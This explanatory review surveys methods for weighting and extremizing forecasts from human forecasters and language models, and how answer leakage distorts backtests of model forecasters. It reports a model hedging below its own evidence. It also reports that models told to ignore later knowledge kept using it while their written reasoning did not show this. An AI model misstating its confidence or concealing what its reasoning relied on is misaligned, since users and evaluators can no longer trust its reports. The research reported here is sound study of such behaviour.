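However, a model may also give a more cautious forecast than its own evidence supports. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a system the researchers built at the investment firm Bridgewater. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model forecast whether a swimming world record would survive for about a month. From the record's 14-year history, it estimated a more than 99% chance of survival in any week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97%, explicitly to hedge against unknowns. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes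 from training on human feedback, and found that changing the prompt did little to stop it.

Their system makes ten forecasts per question, each with its own searches. A supervising model then looks into the disagreements and may revise the average. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that multiplies a forecast's log odds by one number and can add another. The researchers only multiply, which makes the correction identical to the extremizing formula, and they set the multiplier a to √3 in advance to avoid fitting it to the test questions.

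The researchers tested the corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench. The plain average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and extremizing the log-odds mean gave 0.1085. They report 0.1076 for Platt scaling, but they give the same score for the complete system, which includes the supervising model. With the supervisor and no scaling, the score was 0.1125. Scaling therefore improved the score by 0.0049 if the 0.1076 includes the supervisor, or by 0.0064 if it doesn't. Either gain is larger than the 0.0042 from averaging ten forecasts instead of using one.

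Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Forecasts near 50% barely move, and those near 0% or 100% can't improve much. Extremizing pushes forecasts further from 50% without changing which side they are on, so it makes every forecast on the wrong side worse.

A track record can give a better value of a, but only if the old questions resemble the new ones. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to the ForecastBench questions, leaving out each question in turn, the score improved slightly, to 0.1071. When they fitted it to a different set of forecasting questions, the score was 0.1104, worse than with the fixed √3, which was chosen from theory.

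The researchers also calculated which a would have been best in hindsight. It was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for the median of the superforecasters. A likely explanation for the system's higher value is that the model hedged more. If missing information were the only reason to extremize, we would expect the system's value to be lower, because ten runs of one model should share more information than about eight different people. The best a for a language model is thus a poor measure of how independent its forecasts are.

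When comparing a model with people, extremizing only the model's forecasts gives it an advantage unrelated to finding better evidence. Alur and colleagues checked this by extremizing both. Their system, with *a* set to √3, still scored better than the superforecasters did with the value of *a* that gave them the best score. But the difference was not statistically significant, even when the superforecasters' forecasts were not extremized.

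### Mixed results among bot makers

In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, however, bots that extremized their forecasts tended to have lower peer scores. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which draws on a survey of the bots' developers, reports a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots. This is weak evidence, because Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and no result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Developers who extremized may also have differed in other ways, such as which models they used.

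Developers' accounts in Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* conflict on whether extremizing helps. One says that adjusting forecasts after the model produced them was valuable. Another kept an adjustable extremizing step and did better than in the fall, but credits a newer model more. Two others tried extremizing and removed it because it seemed to hurt. A fifth developer's bot fell from 20th place to about 63rd after adding extremizing, but the developer made five other changes at the same time, including one that probably caused the bot to miss questions.

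Differences between models could explain some of this disagreement. One developer blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. Extremizing would make such a model's forecasts worse, and they might need a value of a below 1. A correction that suited o3 in 2025 may not suit its successors.

Developers can check past forecasts before deciding whether to extremize, but small samples make this difficult. With a = √3, a forecast of 90% becomes 98%. This improves the expected Brier score only if events that the bot puts at 90% happen more than 94% of the time. With 100 such forecasts, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 3 points, so developers can't reliably tell from it whether extremizing would help. Fitting one a to all the forecasts uses the data better but still takes many resolved questions.

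### Pools of people and models

In a mixed pool, hedging and missing information need separate corrections. Hedging is specific to each forecaster, so the user should correct it before combining the forecasts. The correction for missing information comes after combining, because it depends on who else is in the pool. Applying one large *a* to the whole pool because its models hedge would also push the human forecasts away from 50%, and those may not need correcting.

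Suppose a human team forecasts 70% and two language models each forecast 62%, with a prior of 50%. Past forecasts show that the models' probabilities are too close to 50% and that their log-odds should be multiplied by a = 1.73, which raises each forecast to 70%. If the two models used the same evidence and the team used independent evidence, the three forecasts represent two separate pieces of evidence, which combine to give 84%. A log-odds pool can do this in one step, with a weight of 1 for the team and 0.87 for each model. Each model's weight would be 0.5 without the correction for hedging, and the increase doesn't mean that the models are more accurate.

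Adding people to a pool of models will usually call for more extremizing, provided the people have different information from the models. In a hypothetical pool of three calibrated models whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the linear multiplier for the average is 1.07. Replacing one model with an equally informed person whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the remaining models' forecasts raises the multiplier to 1.32. The same calculation works with measured correlations.

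How much to extremize also depends on whether the forecasters shared information. In the spring tournament, Metaculus let its Pro forecasters see and discuss each other's forecasts but hid them from the bots. Each Pro's forecast could therefore already include much of what the other Pros knew, which leaves less reason to extremize their average. A pool of Pros and bots might need more extremizing, since neither group saw the other's work.

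## Tournaments and expert panels: what past accuracy adds among humans

Weighting by track record works only if forecasters differ in skill and the accurate ones stay accurate. The largest test of this with people was a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university-based teams to find better ways to forecast world events and combine the forecasts. The Good Judgment Project won every year, partly by identifying its most accurate forecasters and having them work together.

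### How the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters

The project asked volunteers questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and forecasters could update their probabilities until a question closed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned the 2,246 people who began the first season to twelve groups. Some groups received about 45 minutes of training and others none. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, some shared information in teams, and some traded in a prediction market.

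After that season, the researchers put the five best forecasters from each group, 60 people in all, into five separate teams. They called these forecasters superforecasters and described them as the top 2%. In later seasons, the project invited everyone who finished in the top 2% of their group. After one excellent season, superforecasters kept the title unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary forecasters, according to *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024).

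The ranking used each person's average daily Brier score. Anyone who skipped a question got the average score of the other forecasters in their group, which removed most of the advantage of answering only easy questions.

### Selection, training and teamwork

The table shows individual forecasters' average Brier scores in the second season, on questions open for at least a month. The project used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, so its scores here and below are half the published ones.

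| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle of the period when a question was open, training lowered the error of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork lowered the error of trained people by another 22%. The researchers assigned people to these groups mostly at random, so the differences are good estimates of the effects of training and teamwork.

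The superforecasters' error was about a third lower than that of trained ordinary teams, but this gap has several causes. The project did not keep a random half of its best forecasters in ordinary teams, so the gap combines the effect of choosing accurate people with the effect of putting them together. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions instead of 61. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the elite teams did better than expected from their members' individual records. Mellers (2015) concludes in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

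The fourth season better isolates the effect of selection. That year, 122 superforecasters traded independently in their own prediction market. About 100 of them had spent the previous season in an ordinary market or forecasting alone, so they had little or no experience of elite teams. Their market's prices had a Brier score of 0.087 over 136 questions, compared with 0.108 for a market of 404 ordinary traders. Selection can therefore lower error by about 20% without teamwork. This estimate still includes some effect of experience, because most of the season's ordinary forecasters had just joined the project.

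### How well accuracy lasted

Some people chosen for extreme results were lucky, so their results should be closer to average the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of it among the superforecasters in the second season, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same for two years in a row.

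A season's ranking could still partly reflect luck despite this result. The superforecasters moved into better teams just as their luck should have faded, and the two effects could have canceled out. Forecasters who stayed in the same conditions give a better idea of how much of a track record is skill. Atanasov and colleagues followed 549 ordinary forecasters who gave probabilities for two seasons in a row, and found a correlation of 0.38 between their rankings in the two seasons. With that correlation, someone who finished ahead of 95% of the others would be expected to finish ahead of only about 67% the next season. The sample left out people who became superforecasters, which probably lowers the correlation somewhat.

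A user with only one season's rankings, based on roughly 100 questions, should therefore discount most of each forecaster's lead. Rankings in the prediction markets were even less stable, with a correlation of 0.20. One likely reason is that traders can win or lose much of their money on a single large bet, whereas the Brier score limits the effect of any one question.

Even so, the best traders were as good as the best forecasters from the polls (the groups who gave probabilities directly). In the third season, all the superforecasters worked in elite teams and gave probabilities. New superforecasters scored between 0.096 and 0.098, whether they had been promoted from markets, ordinary teams or solo forecasting. Those in their second year did better, scoring about 0.086. The project had chosen both groups on the basis of one top season, so the difference probably comes from practice and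 elite teamwork, or from weaker members leaving.

Information other than past scores also helps identify accurate forecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) studied 743 of the project's forecasters over 199 events. The more accurate ones tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded habits of thought. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the best behavioral predictor of accuracy was how often someone updated their forecasts. A user can observe updating before any questions resolve, so it is useful when track records are short.

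### What weights added to plain averages

The project also used track records to weight people within each crowd. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 study by Atanasov and others at the project, compared these weighted forecasts with market prices. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls, where they forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then adjusted the aggregate's confidence. The team polls' advantage was largest early in long questions. The comparison did not include the superforecasters.

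A market is a demanding standard for a plain average because its prices already reflect track records: traders who have been right have more money to bet, so they can move the price further. Better kinds of market were available than the one in the 2017 study, where traders could trade only with each other. That design works poorly when few people are interested in a question. In the project's third season, a market with an automated trader that always quoted a price had a Brier score 14% lower than the older type. In the fourth season, the newer type and team polls were statistically tied.

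Results from that season also show how much weighting helps compared with choosing better forecasters. The full algorithm in the table weights forecasts by recency and forecasters by past accuracy, then extremizes the result.

| Crowd | Brier score, plain average | Brier score, full algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 430 ordinary forecasters in teams | 0.114 | 0.102 |
| 139 superforecasters in teams | 0.083 | 0.078 |

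The algorithm lowered the ordinary crowd's error by 11% and the superforecasters' by 6%, but accuracy weights account for only part of each gain. Replacing the ordinary crowd with superforecasters lowered the plain average's error by 27%, although that includes the benefits of elite teamwork and greater effort. The weighting was strong, with the most accurate forecaster in the ordinary crowd counting about 16 times as much as the median one.

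The project's 2019 account reports a much larger figure, with its algorithm beating the plain average of a control group by as much as 60%. The control group consisted of different people, so that figure probably also includes the benefits of training, teamwork and selection.

The two crowds were about equally well calibrated, so better weighting could not have made up the difference between them by correcting overconfidence or underconfidence. The superforecasters' whole advantage came from distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Even when Atanasov and colleagues averaged only two of the ten elite teams, 24 to 28 people in total, the Brier score was 0.088, better than the full algorithm achieved with 430 ordinary forecasters.

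Weighting by recency has a practical advantage over weighting by accuracy because it doesn't require any resolved questions. Metaculus's default aggregate weights forecasts by recency but not by past accuracy. The site used to publish a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which also weighted people by their track records.

People's stated probabilities can be worth including in a combined forecast even when a good market exists. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining stated probabilities with market prices was significantly more accurate than prices alone, because the prices did not reflect everything the forecasters knew.

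### Scoring people by what they add to the crowd

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) measures how much worse the crowd would do without each person, because even an accurate forecaster adds little by repeating the crowd's errors.

They first score the crowd's average forecast on a resolved question, using a scale on which a perfect forecast earns 100 and a constant 50% earns 75. (On yes/no questions, the score is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score.) They then remove one person, recalculate the average and score it again. The difference, averaged over all questions that person answered, is the person's contribution. Finally, they drop everyone whose contribution is not positive and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

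In the Anthropic supply chain example, the forecasts of 30%, 40% and 60% average 43.3%, which scores 67.9 because the answer was Yes. Without the language model, the average falls to 35% and the score to 57.8, so the model's contribution is +10.1. Without the human team, the average rises to 50% and the score to 75, so the team's contribution is −7.1.

A little algebra shows what the method rewards. If a crowd has n members, one member forecasts p, the others average m, and the outcome is y, then that member's contribution on the question is

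100 × [2(p − m)(y − m)/n − (p − m)²/n²]

The first term is positive when the forecaster differs from the others in the direction of the outcome, and it grows with the size of the others' error. Suppose nine people's forecasts average 80% and a tenth person says 60%. The tenth person loses 0.8 points if the event happens and gains 3.2 if it doesn't. Someone who always agrees with the crowd gets a contribution of zero, however accurate the crowd is. Easy questions that everyone gets right therefore have little effect on the weights.

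Contribution is not a proper score, because a forecaster can raise their expected score by misreporting what they believe. To maximize it, they should try to move the crowd's average to their own estimate, which means exaggerating their disagreement with the others in proportion to the size of the crowd. If nine others average 80% and the tenth person believes 75%, the tenth should report 30%. Budescu and Chen's volunteers had no reason to do this because the website ranked them on participation and accuracy, but entrants in a tournament that paid for contribution would.

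Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 yes/no questions from a public forecasting website. They used the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, and calculated the weights for each question without using that question. The table shows their scores converted to Brier scores.

| Aggregate | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 220 positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
| 220 positive contributors, weighted equally | 0.135 |
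| All 420, weighted equally | 0.163 |
| Best 220 by own scores, weighted by those scores | 0.199 |
| All 420, weighted by own scores | 0.227 |

Contribution weighting lowered the error by 28% compared with equal weights, and about 60% of that gain came simply from deciding whom to include.

The poor result for weighting by people's own scores is surprising because the Good Judgment Project used accuracy weights successfully. One explanation is that the volunteers chose their own questions and the raw scores did not adjust for difficulty, whereas the Good Judgment Project standardized its scores before using them as weights. How Budescu and Chen turned scores into weights may also matter, because weights directly proportional to scores on their scale would have been nearly equal for most people and could hardly have raised the error this much. The result is therefore good evidence for contribution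 weighting but weaker evidence against using individual accuracy.

Contribution weighting also worked when the weights were based only on questions that had already resolved. On 90 later questions, with weights updated after each one resolved, its Brier score was 0.121, compared with 0.164 for equal weights, and it did better on 71 of the questions. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to several years of data from the geopolitical tournament. In the slides *Contribution weighted model*, Chen describes simulations with only 15 contributors and 40 practice questions, and advises using the method when the crowd contains real expertise.

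That condition did not hold in part of Budescu and Chen's second test, which used the European Central Bank's survey of professional economists. The economists gave probabilities for seven ranges of inflation and of GDP growth. Giving all seven ranges equal probability would score about 57.2. Contribution weighting raised the inflation score from 57.9 to 61.0, but it raised the growth score only from 53.4 to 54.5, which was still worse than equal probabilities.

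### Averaging a few of the best

Choosing the single forecaster with the best record is simpler than weighting everyone, but it relies heavily on luck. For example, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists on a Wall Street Journal panel in the second half of 2005, but in the next six months he ranked 34th on GDP growth and 32nd on inflation (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*).

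Their alternative is to rank everyone by past accuracy and take a plain average of the top three to six. They tested it on 40 sets of estimates from laboratory studies and on about 28,000 forecasts of the US economy from 1969 to 2009. These small crowds were almost always more accurate than the person ranked first and did at least as well as the average of the whole group. The published version, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), extended the analysis to 90 data sets and found that averaging five knowledgeable judges worked well in a wide range of settings.

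A hypothetical committee from the 2012 draft helps to explain why. Its five members forecast attendance at film screenings and miss by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Most of the 96 adults surveyed thought that averaging all five forecasts would give an error of 30. If the members' errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the error would be about 15. The best member alone would miss by 10 and the best two together by about 11, so averaging two would add little error for someone who knew the true ranking. Averaging two is also much safer if the ranking is wrong. Mistaking the third-best member for the best gives an error of 30, but averaging that person with the true best gives only 16.

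Soll (2013) notes that following one expert can still work well when skill varies widely and the user can identify one of the better judges. Few track records are long enough for the user to do this reliably.

Budescu and Chen found a similar pattern when they picked economists by contribution instead of accuracy. For inflation, a plain average of the top six contributors scored highest, at 62.6, while weighting those six by contribution scored 61.6. With fewer than 16 economists, equal weights did better than unequal ones, and with fewer than three, both did worse than averaging everyone. Budescu and Chen identified the best group size after seeing the results, so a user who chooses the size in advance should expect a smaller gain. The result still agrees with the theoretical case for selecting forecasters and weighting them equally.

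### Cooke's classical model: weights from about ten questions

Experts who assess rare risks, such as volcanic eruptions or nuclear accidents, usually have no record of resolved forecasts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), to create one. A panel first answers about ten questions from its own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. The model is the oldest well-tested method for weighting people on very short records.

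The questions ask for quantities, not the probabilities of events. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth is lower. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from these percentages at least as much as the actual expert did. Analysts calculate it with a standard approximation, which the table applies to some possible results from ten questions.

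| True answers in each of the four ranges | Answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.014 |

The second component, informativeness, is higher when the expert concentrates probability in narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst can choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the ten questions. Informativeness varies much less than calibration, since halving the width of every 90% range adds at most about 0.6 to a score that is typically between 1 and 3. The weights therefore depend mostly on calibration, and one or two experts often receive nearly all the weight. If they were equally informative, the expert in the table with two misses would get about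 60 times the weight of the expert with five.

Such large differences in weight after ten questions can be reasonable, because experts can differ greatly in skill. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges has only a 7% chance of missing the truth on three or more of the ten questions. For an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth half the time, the chance is 95%. Ten questions are therefore enough to identify severe overconfidence, but not to rank experts who are nearly equal. Ten yes/no questions would provide less evidence about a forecaster, because a single yes or no is weaker evidence about a probability than a measured quantity is about a range.

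For years, the main evidence for the method came from scoring the weighted forecast on the same questions used to set the weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that this favors performance weighting. He left out one question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and tested them on the omitted question. In this test, performance weights had no clear advantage over equal weights.

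Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased in the other direction. Removing a question that an expert missed raises the expert's weight just before the test on that question. The bias can be large. For the expert with three misses in the table, removing one miss raises the calibration score from 0.31 to 0.73.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tried to reduce this problem by holding out more questions at once. They used 33 panels, calculated weights from 80% of each panel's questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result that lopsided would be about 0.001.

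The measure used was the product of calibration and informativeness. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. Someone who mainly wants to avoid ranges that miss the true value might still prefer equal weights. Budescu and Chen read the earlier comparisons, by Clemen and by Lin and Cheng, as generally favoring Cooke's weights. They also warn that different scoring rules and test questions can produce different weights.

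The evidence tentatively supports using very short records when the questions closely match the task and some experts are badly overconfident. It doesn't show that ten questions are enough to estimate weights for forecasters who are all reasonably good.

### Whether skill carries over to other subjects

Cooke's method assumes that experts who answer the test questions well will also do well on the real ones. Applying tournament track records to a question on a new subject requires a similar assumption.

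On Budescu and Chen's forecasting website, people who contributed on military questions also tended to contribute on policy and politics, but the link to economics was weaker. In the test on later questions, contribution weighting improved forecasts about politics and the military but made those about the economy worse, raising their Brier score from 0.163 to 0.214. Only 16 of the test questions were about the economy, so that result could be due to chance. In the central bank survey, only 59% of the economists were positive contributors for both inflation and growth or for neither, when chance alone would produce about 50%. This suggests that even closely related subjects can require different skills.

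Superforecasters earned their title mainly on questions about world politics that resolved within months. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that their combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30% on such questions. Differences in how the two groups' forecasts were combined may explain part of that lead.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested superforecasters on less familiar subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants forecast 172 questions and had incentives both to be accurate and to write persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and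 wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists their subjects as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both clearly beat educated members of the public. Superforecasters' skill thus seems to carry over enough to match specialists in their own fields, but not to justify giving superforecasters more weight there. The tournament had only 38 questions, several on the same topic, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants also argued with each other, so the superforecasters may have learned some of what the experts knew.

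Superforecasters and experts also both underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Giving either group more weight would have done little to correct the combined forecast on those questions.

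## Tests on resolved questions: how contamination distorts a model's record

In a backtest, researchers choose a past date, try to limit a language model to information from before it, and ask the model about events that have since resolved. This can produce several hundred scores in an afternoon. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the answers often reach the model anyway. A user who weights models by their backtest scores may then reward them for remembering or looking up answers, which won't help with new questions.

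### How answers reach the model

A model's training data may include reports of the event it is asked to forecast. Researchers try to avoid this by using questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, but developers publish cutoffs as rough guidance for users, and the dates can be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, and the model's answers denied any knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. That answer may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions that resolved after the model's release.

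Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date doesn't eliminate contamination. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast 477 Metaculus questions using only knowledge from before 2023. The models did much better on questions that resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. When the researchers also asked for written reasoning, about 98% of it contained no reference to later events, so reading it would not have revealed that the models were using later knowledge. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before the date they are given.

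Models can also find the answer by searching the web, even with a date filter. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. They used a language model to check about 39,000 results. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and for 55% on DuckDuckGo. One result was a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches through 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

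These leaks can greatly improve a model's score. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 when it read only clean pages and 0.11 when it read only pages with strong leaks. The average effect in an ordinary backtest would be smaller, because most questions had no such page on Google and a real search mixes leaky pages with clean ones.

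Hindsight can also affect which pages a search engine ranks highly. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018. The results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died, and a model that knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known backtest had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

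Questions based on news articles have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such data set included the question of whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would think to ask that in advance, so a model can guess that the answer is Yes. A small language model from 2021, fine-tuned on earlier questions from the same data set, got over 80% of the yes/no questions right without any news.

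### Why a faint memory is enough

A model doesn't have to remember an answer clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the model's honest forecast and the outcome:

contaminated forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is 0 if the model remembers nothing and 1 if it remembers the answer perfectly. The mixture multiplies the honest forecast's squared error by (1 − w)², so w = 0.5 removes 75% of the error and w = 0.3 removes 51%. For example, if the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.09. The score improves most on surprising outcomes, where the honest forecast would have been far off.

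Zhang and Stadie tested the effect of contamination by continuing to train two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of text). The text included invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's stories stated the outcomes, and the other's left them out. One story stating the outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01 on average, 16 stories by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 stories, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest. Competing models' Brier scores often differ by only a few hundredths, so even light contamination can change their order.

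### Douven's test of 15 models

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured how misleading a contaminated record can be. He asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 yes/no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The questions had resolved between June 2024 and March 2026, and each had at least 75 traders. Five models were small enough to run on a local computer, and the other ten were larger commercial models. None could search the web, so any information they had about the outcomes came from training.

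The latest cutoff among the models was August 2025, so Douven called a question clean if it resolved after September 1, 2025. His original set of 208 questions had 48 clean ones, and he added 46 more to make 94.

On the original set, the large models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.254 and the small models' had 0.345, which is 35.8% higher. On the clean questions, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, a gap of only 8.9%. The small models' score hardly changed, while the large models went from about as good as a constant 50% forecast to clearly worse. The gap was still only 13.4% on the 48 clean questions from the original set, so the 46 added questions don't explain why it narrowed.

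The ranking of individual models changed too. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.53, and some models moved a long way.

| Model | Training cutoff | Rank on original 208 questions | Rank on 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | September 2024 | 7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | November 2024 | 9 | 5 |
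| LLaMA 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 14 | 6 |

Contamination can't explain all of these moves. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 have the same cutoff, and only 27 of the original questions resolved before it, yet one fell seven places and the other rose four. Douven acknowledges that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking of individual models. The narrowing gap between large and small models is stronger evidence, because averaging over several models reduces the noise.

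Douven concludes that much of the large models' apparent advantage came from knowing the outcomes. That may be true, but comparing scores before and after a cutoff can't prove it. Zhang and Stadie ran the same kind of comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have learned the outcomes in training, yet four did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale. They did better because their background knowledge was fresher for those questions. Most of Douven's large models had later cutoffs than the small ones, so they also had fresher knowledge of the events behind many of the original questions.

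The distinction between remembered answers and fresh background knowledge matters less for someone choosing weights, because neither justifies a large weight on next year's questions. Fresh knowledge is a real advantage, but it fades as a model ages, and a search tool can supply it to older models.

### What contaminated scores do to weights

Suppose a user wants to combine the average forecast of Douven's large models with that of his small ones. The formula for two forecasters gives the best weights if we assume, as in earlier examples, that luck contributes 0.15 to each Brier score and that the two groups' errors correlate at 0.6.

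| Questions used to set the weights | Brier scores (large, small) | Weight on large models | Added error on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 208 | 0.254 and 0.345 | 86% | 0.009 |
| Clean 94 | 0.312 and 0.340 | 60% | 0 |
| None (equal weights) | not needed | 50% | 0.001 |

The last column shows how much worse each choice would do on clean questions than the best weights. Using the contaminated record does more harm than using no record. Inverse Brier weights would limit this harm because they always stay close to equal. They give the large models 58% of the weight on the original questions and 52% on the clean ones.

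Contamination can give the most weight to the worse forecaster. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that resolved in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23.

Contamination also leads to too much extremizing. Suppose that, without leaked answers, a model would forecast 60% on a set of questions where 60% of the events happen. If leaked answers move each forecast halfway toward the outcome, the model will instead forecast 80% for events that happened and 30% for those that didn't. Its 80% forecasts will always come true, so an extremizing exponent fitted to its record will be very large. On a new question, that exponent would turn a 60% forecast into near certainty.

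### Complementary errors or less overconfidence?

Douven also tested whether a computer could learn a better way to combine the models than averaging them. He trained two methods on the 160 original questions that were not clean and tested them on the 94 that were. One was logistic regression, which gives each model a weight, adds up the weighted forecasts and converts the total into a probability. The other was a small neural network, which can also learn more complicated rules. A third, much simpler rule came from a program that searched for short formulas to imitate a version of the network. It uses only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5:

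forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Gemini Pro's probability − Claude Haiku's probability)))

The table compares these methods with plain averages and with a constant forecast of 50%. The last column gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Brier score on clean questions | Compared with always saying 50% | AUC |
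|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.009 better | 0.633 |
| Two-model formula | 0.243 | 0.007 better | – |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – | 0.500 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.014 worse | 0.657 |
| Plain mean | 0.313 | 0.063 worse | 0.498 |
| Median | 0.343 | 0.093 worse | – |

Douven concludes that the learned methods won by exploiting complementary errors, where some models' mistakes help to correct others', but most of the improvement in Brier score has a simpler explanation. Always forecasting 50% would have beaten the mean by 0.063 without using the models at all, which is about seven-eighths of logistic regression's 0.072 gain. No individual model beat the neural network's score of 0.264, so none beat the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast scores.

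The two-model formula shows how much a forecaster can gain from caution alone. The difference between two probabilities is between −1 and 1, so the formula can only produce forecasts between about 27% and 73%. If Gemini Pro gives 70% and Claude Haiku gives 50%, the result is 55%. The formula's score is also slightly inflated, because the network it approximates was trained on nearly all the original questions, including most of the 48 clean ones.

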